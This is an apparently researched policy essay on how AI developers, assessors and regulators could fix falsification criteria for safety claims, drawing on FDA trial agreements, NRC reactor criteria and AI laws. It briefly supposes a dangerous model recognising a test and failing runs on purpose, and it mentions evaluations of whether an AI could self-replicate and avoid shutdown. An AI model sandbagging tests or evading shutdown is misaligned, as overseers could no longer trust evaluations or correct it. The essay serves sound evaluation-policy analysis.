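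METR and Anthropic disagreed more seriously in November, when METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold, and this was a harder test of the terms. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

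Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This is a better reason than most for keeping evidence secret, though it is also convenient for Anthropic because the same information is commercially valuable.

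Readers can't examine the published disagreement, so they have to trust either METR's reading of the ambiguous evidence or Anthropic's. A second assessor, bound by the same confidentiality, could look at the redacted material and report whether it reached the same estimate. Anthropic's newer terms might also help, because the causes of a research speed-up don't obviously fit any of the redaction categories that UA.News lists. McCandlish says that METR's study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so nobody has yet seen how narrowly Anthropic will interpret those categories when METR next finds something Anthropic would rather not share.

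## Can regulators and developers bind themselves to criteria in advance?

METR can object in public if Anthropic redacts too much, but it has nobody to appeal to. In two older industries, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, US law gives that role to a public authority. Before a trial starts, a drug company can agree with its regulator on what the trial will measure. A nuclear power station's licence lists the tests its builder must pass before loading fuel. Both systems have mostly held people to what they agreed, but both have also had to drop some criteria.

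### Agreeing on a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls its advance agreements on trial plans Special Protocol Assessments. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company planning the main trial of a new drug normally meets the agency first, then sends in the full plan, including the statistical analysis, with a list of specific questions. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it accepts the plan, it confirms in writing that the critical parts are adequate: who can enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes used to judge the drug) and the analysis. A trial that has already begun doesn't qualify.

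A company that can't get an agreement with the FDA may still run its trial, but it risks learning, after years and many millions of dollars, that it measured the wrong thing. An agreement settles what a result will count as evidence for, but it doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA later judges the application as a whole, and a drug can meet its endpoint but have unacceptable side effects.

Once testing begins, the law allows changes to the agreement only if both sides agree in writing or the director of the responsible FDA division decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing began. The issue must matter for judging whether the drug is safe or works. The FDA's examples include new data that cast doubt on an agreed endpoint, safety concerns about similar drugs, a major shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease, and false or missing information in the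 company's request.

The director must give the company written reasons and offer a meeting before deciding, and the company can appeal to more senior officials afterwards. If the company departs from the agreed plan in any important way, the FDA is no longer bound by it. The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew fewer than 1% of them.

This exit clause works much like Popper's rule for rescuing a theory. Whoever uses it has to point to something new about the world, so a regulator can't use it merely because it regrets its decision. The clause's weakness is that the FDA, a party to the agreement, also judges whether its own reason for leaving is good enough.

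### How Amarin lost its agreement

Amarin's drug Vascepa, made from fish oil, lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In July 2009 the company and the FDA signed an agreement for the ANCHOR trial, which would test Vascepa on people who took statins for their cholesterol but still had high triglycerides. The main endpoint was the percentage change in triglycerides over 12 weeks. Doctors treat these patients to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe.

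Besides evidence from the surrogate, the FDA required Amarin to start a much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count heart attacks and strokes directly, and to enrol at least half the trial's patients before applying for approval. Amarin put the cost of this requirement at more than $100 million.

In ANCHOR, the difference in triglycerides between Vascepa and the placebo was 21.5%, and the FDA accepted that Amarin had followed the plan and met its goals. Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. That October, a committee of outside experts voted 9 to 2 that the FDA should not approve the new use until REDUCE-IT had finished. The FDA withdrew the agreement 13 days later.

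An FDA official gave the reasons under oath when Amarin sued the agency over a related matter. Rosebraugh (2015), in *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh*, describes three large trials of other drugs, whose results became public in March 2010, December 2011 and March 2013, the last and largest with 25,673 patients. In all three, adding the drug to a statin lowered triglycerides but did not significantly reduce heart attacks and similar events. ANCHOR's triglyceride result was still accurate, but the FDA no longer believed it showed that the drug would reduce those events.

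Amarin had some grounds for complaint. It argued that the other drugs belonged to different classes and worked differently. The FDA and Amarin had also kept triglycerides as the measure when they amended their agreement in May 2010, two months after the first of the three trials reported its results. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each withdrawal erodes the value of these agreements, particularly when the study is complete or nearly complete.

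But the FDA doesn't seem to have invented a reason to get rid of Amarin. Rosebraugh explains that the same three trials also led it to remove its approvals of two competing drugs, Trilipix and Niaspan, for use alongside statins. More senior officials upheld the withdrawal twice. The FDA also told Amarin that a good result from REDUCE-IT would change its mind.

In the REDUCE-IT trial, reported in 2018, Vascepa lowered the risk of major cardiovascular events by about a quarter, and the FDA approved the drug for that purpose in 2019. Patients benefited about equally whether or not their triglycerides had come down to a normal level, so the FDA was probably right to doubt that triglycerides could show whether the drug reduced cardiovascular risk.

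The proxy tasks in AI safety tests are surrogates too. Suppose Heron failed every run of The Last Ones, and somebody then showed that similar models can break into real companies by another route. Heron's test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer be good evidence that it can't break into companies. An agreement needs an exit clause for this case, even if nobody disputes the measurements.

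### Acceptance criteria for a reactor

Under Part 52 of its rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a single licence to build and run a reactor. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion. By law, the criteria must be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant has been built and will run as licensed, as NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2022) explains. The word "sufficient" protects the builder, because anyone who thinks of a better test late in construction has to seek a change to the licence through a separate procedure.

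The builder closes each criterion by sending the NRC a notice that explains how it did the work and why the result meets the standard. At least 225 days before it plans to load fuel, the builder must describe how it will complete the criteria still open. If something later undermines a closed criterion, such as damage to a part that had passed its test, the builder must report how it fixed the problem. The NRC reviews every notice and inspects a sample of the work.

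*Operation under a combined license*, a regulation in the online eCFR, bars the plant from operating until the NRC finds that the criteria are met. The NRC must announce the plan to operate at least 180 days before fuel loading, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial case that a criterion has not been or will not be met, and that the specific consequences would leave the public without adequate protection.

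The builder has to satisfy the NRC on every criterion, but an outsider who disagrees must produce evidence to get a hearing. Outsiders also can't use the hearing to argue that a criterion is too weak, because the NRC set the criteria when it issued the licence.

That makes a challenge difficult, as the local group Nuclear Watch South found at Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia. In 2020, it complained that the builder's notices about the reactor's concrete walls and shield building lacked detail. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, the commissioners refused a hearing because the group hadn't consulted the builder about the missing information, identified which part of a notice was deficient, or explained what danger would follow. Blanton notes in *ITAAC Hearing Process Lessons Learned* that this was the only petition to contest whether Vogtle's two new reactors met their criteria, so nobody has yet seen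 how a full hearing would go.

Vogtle Unit 3 was the first reactor that the NRC cleared to start up under this process (NRC 2022). The inspection hours below come from the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. The other figures come from *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* by Roberts, who managed the criteria for the builder.

| Vogtle Unit 3 | |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria when the NRC issued the licence, February 2012 | 875 |
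| Acceptance criteria at the end | 398 |
| Licence amendments and other licensing changes, Units 3 and 4 together | 215 |
| Hours of direct NRC inspection | About 34,400 |
| Builder reports that all criteria are met | 29 July 2022 |
| NRC agrees, and the plant may load fuel | 3 August 2022 |

The last step took five days because the two sides had already settled almost everything. But by then more than half of the original criteria were gone, many of them deleted by licence amendments listed in the NRC's *ITAAC Review Status Report* (2022). Roberts advises future builders to leave out criteria that are redundant or merely repeat a regulation, which suggests that some of the 875 added little. The NRC's own *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) found that some criteria were too restrictive or used poorly defined terms, even though the NRC had already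 certified the standard reactor design.

One criterion changed after the plant had failed to meet it. Two neighbouring buildings had to stand at least 3 inches apart (4 inches until 2018) so that they wouldn't collide in an earthquake. A bulge in one wall left a gap of only 2 3/16 inches at one spot. According to NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), a licensing board's ruling, the builder asked to lower the minimum there to 2 1/16 inches.

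The new threshold was obviously chosen with the wall in mind, but the requirement behind the 3-inch rule didn't change. The buildings still had to stay at least an inch apart in the earthquake the plant was designed for, and the builder had to apply publicly and present analyses showing that they would. Local campaigners used their right to object. The board rejected their petition for lack of an admissible argument, but NRC staff had granted the amendment six days earlier, which makes the right to object look weaker than it should.

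### What AI agreements lack

AI has few measures that are as widely accepted as a tape measure, since a model's score can depend on the harness, the token budget and whether the model recognises the test. Still, some results are nearly as clear. If Heron completes all 32 steps of a fixed network attack within a fixed budget, reviewers can confirm it from the logs. It is harder to agree on what to conclude if Heron fails to complete the attack, and ANCHOR shows that medicine has this problem too.

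The other factors that make these agreements hold have little to do with how mature the science is. One is that both sides know beforehand who the judge will be, such as the director of an FDA division for a drug trial or the NRC for a reactor. Anthropic, by contrast, judges its own risk assessments. OpenAI and Apollo have published no procedure for deciding whether one of OpenAI's four claims has failed.

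Advance commitments also bind more firmly when their exit clauses are narrow enough to be rarely used. The FDA can't withdraw from an agreement without new scientific grounds, and the builder of the Vogtle nuclear plant couldn't relax a criterion without the NRC's consent. AI companies often give sensible reasons for rewriting their frameworks, but they need only their own boards' approval to do so.

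Legal force matters most, mainly because it determines what happens before anyone has made a decision. A new drug stays off the market and a finished reactor stays idle until the regulator acts, so the companies behind them have a strong reason to agree on criteria early and produce the evidence. A US AI developer can generally release a model unless someone stops it, so it loses nothing by going ahead without a criterion if it and the assessor can't agree on one.

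A legislature could provide a judge, an exit clause and legal force without waiting for better evaluations. The laws passed so far provide some of that force but leave most of the criteria to developers.

### What AI laws fix in advance

The European Union, California and New York all require the largest developers to have written rules for managing severe risks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

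| Rule | Who writes the criterion | Who can reject it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The developer | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody before release | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if the state's attorney general sues |
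| RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody before release | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The European Code comes closest to requiring a falsification criterion. Its safety chapter asks each developer to set risk acceptance criteria, normally as capability tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the developer's model can already do. The chapter also asks the developer to explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it is.

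The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to show developers what a framework might look like, describes a tier for cyber-attacks. A model reaches this tier if, after proper elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer would need security strong enough to keep most attackers from stealing its weights. METR notes that developers may choose different tiers, and that its own tier descriptions don't always specify how to measure them.

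METR's cyber tier is a far better criterion than "low risk", but parties could still disagree about whether a model meets it. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was probably over METR's threshold, because it completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert well over eight hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint completed it in only 3 of 10. That checkpoint might have solved more or fewer than half of a set of eight-hour challenges, and the developer's choice of challenges could affect the result.

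Someone outside the company can at least reject a bad choice of criteria. Developers that sign the Code have to give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each new model, and the Commission can demand more information or test a model itself. The Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret "measurable" or "acceptable". The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is enough to make the Commission's interpretation matter to the company.

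SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They may change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

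*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to apply SB 53, explains the thinking behind the law. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

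But a company's claims can be checked only if they could fail the check, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid such claims. It punishes broken promises without setting a minimum for what companies must promise. Suppose Heron's developer writes in its framework that it will withhold Heron if the model completes the network attack once in ten runs. If the developer releases Heron after a completed run, the attorney general has an easy case. A competitor that promises only to "weigh all relevant evidence" could release the same model after the same result, and the state would struggle to show a breach.

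California may still be able to correct this. The Carnegie study lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that the state faces early in implementation, along with which companies to cover and how to sort reports of incidents. It also says that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. If officials decided that a framework must name the test, the threshold and the person who judges the result, the incentive would largely disappear. (Some of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives incident reports, so its recommendations may reach the people who have to act on them.)

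The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Most of these companies would probably care more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the money.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The final act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could become the named judge that California lacks, if it gets the staff and the authority to question a developer's criteria.

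Dropping the ban weakened the act, but the ban had no falsification criterion either. Nobody had specified which test result would make a risk unreasonable, so a court would have had to decide after the harm, or shortly before it, with each side's experts defending a different threshold.

### Two voluntary pledges

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House containing four undated commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines that followed on 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee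 meet to review compliance.

A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is at least refutable, because it depends on whether the company has one on 1 January. The companies could still argue about the word "auditor". METR, one of the assessors that OpenAI counts towards the accord, does its risk assessments unpaid, so it can hardly be called hired. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that misses the date faces only criticism.

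None of the deadlines concerns what the auditors find. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive a damning report the following autumn and still have met every deadline in the accord. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could include thresholds for models, but each company will write its own.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is vaguer still. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips a test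 can therefore say the test wasn't appropriate.

Neither the accord nor the Paris Call specifies a test result that would count as failure. The accord could still be useful, because an auditor already in place can help write criteria for the next model. The Paris Call's shared alerts might also warn assessors early about the kind of discovery that ended Amarin's agreement.

### The case against freezing criteria

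Nuclear engineers had decades of experience with reactors and still changed or removed hundreds of criteria for a single plant. AI developers know much less about what they are building. A criterion that looks sensible in January might rest on a benchmark that every model passes by June, or miss an attack that nobody has thought of. If the law prevents changes to that criterion, developers must keep running a useless test, and the public may mistake a pass for evidence of safety.

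Slow procedures would make this worse. Roberts reports that the NRC took 223 days on average to approve a licence amendment at Vogtle, and never fewer than 52 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At the NRC's average pace, a developer that found a mistake in a criterion for the first model would get permission to correct it long after releasing the second.

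These are good reasons not to write thresholds into a statute, but they don't count against fixing a criterion for one model and one round of tests. The FDA's law sets the rules for making and leaving an agreement, but lets the parties choose the measure, such as triglyceride levels. Legislators could likewise require a criterion, a judge and an exit clause for every safety claim used to justify an AI release, and let the developer and the assessor choose the test. The FDA's 45-day target for reviewing a plan is also closer to the pace of AI development than legislation is.

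An AI law should also adopt only part of the nuclear standard, letting parties agree on tests that are necessary, but not "sufficient", to show that a model is safe. Nobody knows enough to list sufficient tests, and a developer that passed such a list might claim a right to release its model. Failing a necessary test would refute the safety claim, but the regulator could still consider other evidence after a pass, as the FDA does with a drug that has met its endpoint.

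An exit clause for Heron could follow the FDA's closely. After the first scored run, the criterion could change only if both sides agreed in writing and published their reasons, or if a named reviewer who works for neither side decided that evidence unavailable at the signing shows the test doesn't bear on the claim. If researchers discovered a new way for models to attack companies, the assessor could use the clause. If Heron completed the attack and its developer then objected that the simulated network has no defenders, the reviewer would reject the objection, because the developer knew that when it signed.

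It also matters what happens to the claim when someone uses the clause. When the FDA withdrew Amarin's agreement, the new use stayed unapproved until Amarin provided better evidence. Similarly, if Heron's criterion turns out to be faulty, the developer should no longer be able to use any tests Heron passed to support the claim, and should have to agree on a new test. Otherwise a developer facing a bad result would gain by finding a fault in the criterion, which is usually possible.

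An expiry date reduces the need for the exit clause. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a discovery makes a criterion obsolete. A criterion fixed for six months would then have a 74% chance of lasting its full term. Over four years, roughly the time between Amarin's agreement and its withdrawal, that chance would fall to 9%. The 5% is invented, and the real figure for AI could well be higher, which would favour even shorter terms.

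The parties have to specify whether the claim expires along with the criterion. If only the criterion expires, the developer can go on calling Heron safe with no criterion left for refuting the claim. If both expire, the developer must either test Heron again under an updated criterion or stop making the claim. The second rule is more burdensome for the developer, but it means the tests are updated to reflect new discoveries about how to attack a model or elicit its capabilities, without anyone having to win an argument about whether those discoveries were important enough to reopen the agreement.

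## Can agreement hold when the parties want different things from testing?

A careful exit clause is of little use if one side stops wanting the agreement to work once a bad result arrives. Popper did not think logic could prevent this. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he offered falsifiability as "a proposal for an agreement or convention" and wrote that people can discuss such a proposal reasonably only if they have "some purpose in common". In his view, they can't choose that purpose by argument alone. Someone who wants science to provide certain and irrevocable truths will reject the proposal.

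Popper later softened this, writing in a footnote that reasonable discussion is always possible between people who are interested in truth and ready to listen to each other. He conceded little, because an interest in truth is itself a common purpose. A developer and an assessor can share that purpose and still want to use the truth differently.

In *Falsifiability*, Popper adds that a conflict over aims can go unnoticed for a long time. While a science develops slowly, those who want to preserve its current system and those who want to test it have little to argue about. The conflict becomes acute when new experiments threaten the system. Those who want to test it welcome the results as a discovery, while those who want to preserve it see a collapse and try to explain the results away. Similarly, the developer and the assessor would learn very little from ten clean tests of Heron about whether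 they want the same thing, but they will find out when Heron fails one.

### Five reasons to test a model

People test AI models for at least five reasons. If an assessor gets one harmful answer from Heron, what that result means depends on why the assessor was testing.

| Purpose | Tests that suit it | What one harmful answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the model | Tests whose result nobody can predict | A clue to follow up |
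| Finding faults to fix | Attacks that are likely to succeed | A fault to repair |
| Permitting a release | A fixed test with a pass mark | Perhaps nothing, if Heron is still above the mark |
| Proving danger to policymakers | Realistic and expensive trials | Far too little to justify intervening |
| Assuring the public | Simple tests that outsiders can repeat | A reason for distrust |

In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), Burden, Tešić and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research cultures. They distinguished three motives for testing: comparing systems, understanding them and giving assurance about them. Benchmarking, which mainly serves comparison, accounted for 57% of the papers. "Evals", which test for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, accounted for 10%, and methods taken from software verification for 8%. They chose the papers partly for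 variety, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field. Still, most of the existing methods an assessor could use were probably designed to rank systems.

People who test models to rank them usually report an average, while those who test for assurance look for the worst case. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in each of 100 subjects. Another does so 40% of the time on nerve agents and 0.1% of the time in each of the other 99 subjects. Their averages are 2% and 0.5%. A company choosing a chatbot might prefer the second model for its lower average, and a regulator might forbid it because of its answers on nerve agents, though both have read the results correctly.

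The parties may not notice beforehand that they want different things, because they use the same words. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses want to know whether it can automate their work, and all of them call the test a "capability evaluation".

Even the people who build safety tests may not use them as they intended. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers described using benchmarks to track progress, compare models and hold companies accountable. But those in industry said that their own safety decisions relied on internal tests, red-team attacks and records of real use. One said that a bad score had no clear consequences, and that companies often publicised benchmarks as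 PR. Li and colleagues recruited the five through their own contacts and social media, so the study can't show how common these views are.

The interviewees also disagreed about what to do when human graders can't agree on which answers are harmful. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree. He put his expert graders through training sessions and several rounds of grading to bring their judgements closer together. Another thought the disagreement was worth recording, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes.

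A falsification criterion has to include a rule for counting answers that graders disagree about. Suppose five graders read 1,000 of Heron's answers. A majority calls 12 of them harmful, and 60 draw an objection from at least one grader. The claim that fewer than 2% of the answers are harmful is true if the majority decides (1.2%) and false if any objection counts (6%). The majority rule suits a developer who wants a stable figure for comparing versions, while counting every objection makes more sense for someone who has to reassure people from many backgrounds.

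Fixing faults can also ruin a test for other purposes. An assessor who wants to help Heron's engineers will choose the 1,000 requests most likely to break it. If 200 of them do, that doesn't mean Heron fails 20% of the time in ordinary use. And if the engineers then train Heron on those requests and it refuses all 1,000, the result is little evidence of how it will handle requests it wasn't trained on. An interviewee told Li and colleagues that a test prompt is valid only as long as nobody else has seen it. The parties can serve both purposes by giving the engineers one set of requests and keeping another back, but they have to divide the requests before anyone starts fixing faults.

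### What each side stands to lose

Two parties can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it, because a mistake would cost them different amounts. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the cost of holding back a safe model, and *H* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. A party should therefore block the release when

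*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose Heron's developer thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The highest probability of danger it will accept is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A regulator who thinks it would be 99 times as bad has a limit of 1%. Suppose the tests leave a 4% probability that Heron is dangerous. If delaying a safe model counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm from delay is 0.96. The developer would release Heron, because it puts the expected harm from release at only 0.36 (0.04 × 9). The regulator puts it at 3.96 (0.04 × 99) and would delay release.

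(The formula assumes that holding back a dangerous model costs nothing. If a delay costs the same either way, the limits become *D*/*H*, or about 11% and 1%, so this hardly matters here.)

These limits also determine how many tests each party wants. Suppose both start with a 20% probability that Heron is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would complete the simulated network attack in 1% of runs and a safe model never would. Each clean run then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99. The developer reaches its limit of 10% after 81 clean runs, while the regulator needs 320 to reach 1%. After 180 clean runs the probability is about 4%, which is below the developer's limit but above the regulator's, so they have the disagreement described above.

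In this example, the two parties would never disagree about a refutation. One completed run would prove to both that Heron is dangerous, because a safe model never completes the attack. Their different purposes change only how much testing it takes to support the claim. This is a good reason to begin negotiations with the result that would refute a claim, since that is easier to agree on. The advantage is smaller for claims about rates, where a result can be inconclusive.

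Removing the difference can also be cheap. AISI estimated a cost of $46 a run for GLM-5.2, and at that rate the 239 extra runs that the regulator wants would cost about $11,000. A developer would be foolish to spend months arguing about the purpose of testing to save so little. Extra tests can't settle everything, though, and a trial with human volunteers would cost far more.

The limits can also change. A developer's limit may be high partly because other people would suffer most of the harm. If the total harm is 99 and the developer expects to bear only 9 of it, a law that made it pay for everything would lower its limit from 10% to 1% without changing its values. Competition can raise the limit. If a rival is about to launch and a delay now costs the developer three times as much, its limit rises from 10% to 25%. The developer may therefore sincerely accept a strict criterion in a quiet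 month and find it unreasonable in the week that Heron fails, so Popper's remark about crises applies even if nobody has been dishonest.

### Does someone have to prove danger, or safety?

A limit on *p* doesn't specify who has to produce the evidence. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, looks for evidence strong enough to justify stopping a company. He complains that existing tests can show that a model is probably safe, if it does badly, but can't show that it is dangerous. Leading models had matched biology PhD students on a difficult test of knowledge, but knowing facts about viruses is not the same as being able to make one. If a company adds a test of fixing failed laboratory procedures, then one of coaching beginners in a laboratory, a sceptic can reasonably ask for a harder test after each. Righetti feared that models would soon pass every available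 test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause.

Righetti proposes working backwards from a trial that would convince nearly everyone. Non-experts would spend three months trying to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, each with $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory. Half would have an AI mentor, and the others could only search the internet. If this is impractical or unethical, he still wants people to agree in advance on tests realistic enough to "clearly justify action".

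Even that trial could leave the question open. With 100 people in each group, the participants' budgets alone would total $10 million. Suppose five people succeed with the AI and one succeeds without it. If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to the AI group about 11% of the time. The result therefore wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe either, because the AI may have made success five times as likely. Righetti accepts that people would also disagree about the threshold, and asks whether a success rate of 5%, or even 50%, would be frightening enough to justify drastic action.

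*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes making developers prove that their models are safe, as builders of nuclear plants must. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to show that its work stays below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock and 1 in 100,000 for a global threat from biological weapons made with AI. By the formula above, a limit of 1 in 100,000 suits someone who thinks the harm would be 99,999 times as bad as the delay.

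No amount of ordinary testing is likely to meet that limit. Suppose again that Heron starts with a 20% probability of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance of recognising the test and failing every run on purpose. However many clean runs the assessor collects, the probability of danger can't fall below

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) ≈ 0.25%

That is about 1 in 400, which would satisfy the regulator with the 1% limit but is about 250 times the biological limit. Wasil and colleagues therefore also want evidence about a model's internal workings and how it was trained, though they acknowledge that much of the research this requires is at an early stage.

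*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts Righetti's approach with the demand for affirmative evidence of safety. It also quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. If that is right, a strict demand for proof of safety would stop most powerful models today, while a demand for proof of danger would let most of them through. Two parties who seem to be arguing about the details of a test may really disagree about which kind of proof to require.

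Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what kind of activity releasing a model is. Righetti cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle is attractive if releasing a model is like publishing a book. Wasil and colleagues compare releasing a model to running a reactor, where nobody expects the neighbours to prove that an accident is coming. The reactor comparison seems stronger for a model that may help people make weapons than for one that has never come near a dangerous threshold. The parties could let the burden depend on how close the model is to that threshold. A developer whose earlier model failed a simple knowledge test might owe no further proof, while one whose model has passed every test short of Righetti's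 trial would have to show that it is safe.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Popper may have asked for too much. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people often agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. One person may want to protect endangered species out of a duty to nature, and another because an obscure plant might contain a medicine, but both can support the same law.

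Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They addressed a divide between researchers who worry about the harms of present systems and those who worry about more distant harms, and proposed that the two groups work together on policies both could support, each for its own reasons.

Karnofsky makes a similar claim for if-then commitments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, describes the approach as "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress" in a call for research on evaluations, and adds that it relies on accurate evaluations.

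Karnofsky's claim is about people with different forecasts, which are easier to accommodate than different purposes. Someone who thinks dangerous models are 30 years away loses almost nothing by promising to pause when one appears. The promise becomes hard to keep only when a test suggests that one has appeared, and by then what they would lose by pausing may matter more to them than the forecast that made the promise easy to sign. Agreement before such a test result is therefore weak evidence that the parties will agree afterward.

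Sunstein's idea does cover parties with different purposes, but their agreement is secure only while those purposes lead them to the same action. Suppose Heron's engineers and an assessor agree to test Heron on 300 requests. The engineers want to find faults, and the assessor wants to reassure the public. If Heron refuses every request, both are content. If it gives three harmful answers, the engineers will want to read them, retrain Heron and run the same 300 requests again. The assessor will want 300 new requests, because the public would not be reassured by a pass on requests Heron had practised on. If the agreement states only that the developer "may correct faults and retest", it permits either retest.

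The parties need to look for the results on which their purposes conflict and write a rule for each, but they don't need a common purpose for every result. To find the conflicts, each side could privately write down what it would do after 0, 3 and 30 harmful answers, and then they could compare what they wrote. If the engineers would release Heron after three harmful answers and the assessor would object, the clause covering that result needs work.

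Sunstein also described people who agree on a general principle but not on what it requires in particular cases. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is an agreement of this kind. Such an agreement can be a sensible start for a constitution, which courts will later interpret, but it is nearly useless as a falsification criterion, which has to decide particular cases.

### What happened when opponents designed a test together

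In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand what its results would mean. Two recent examples help show how much such an agreement can achieve.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people in 2023 to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were experts concerned about the risk, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in prediction tournaments. Over eight weeks they debated the question and searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

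| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical participants | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Participants changed their views little, and many said the changes did not come from the arguments they had heard. The two sides did find a test they both considered relevant, which was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point in expectation.

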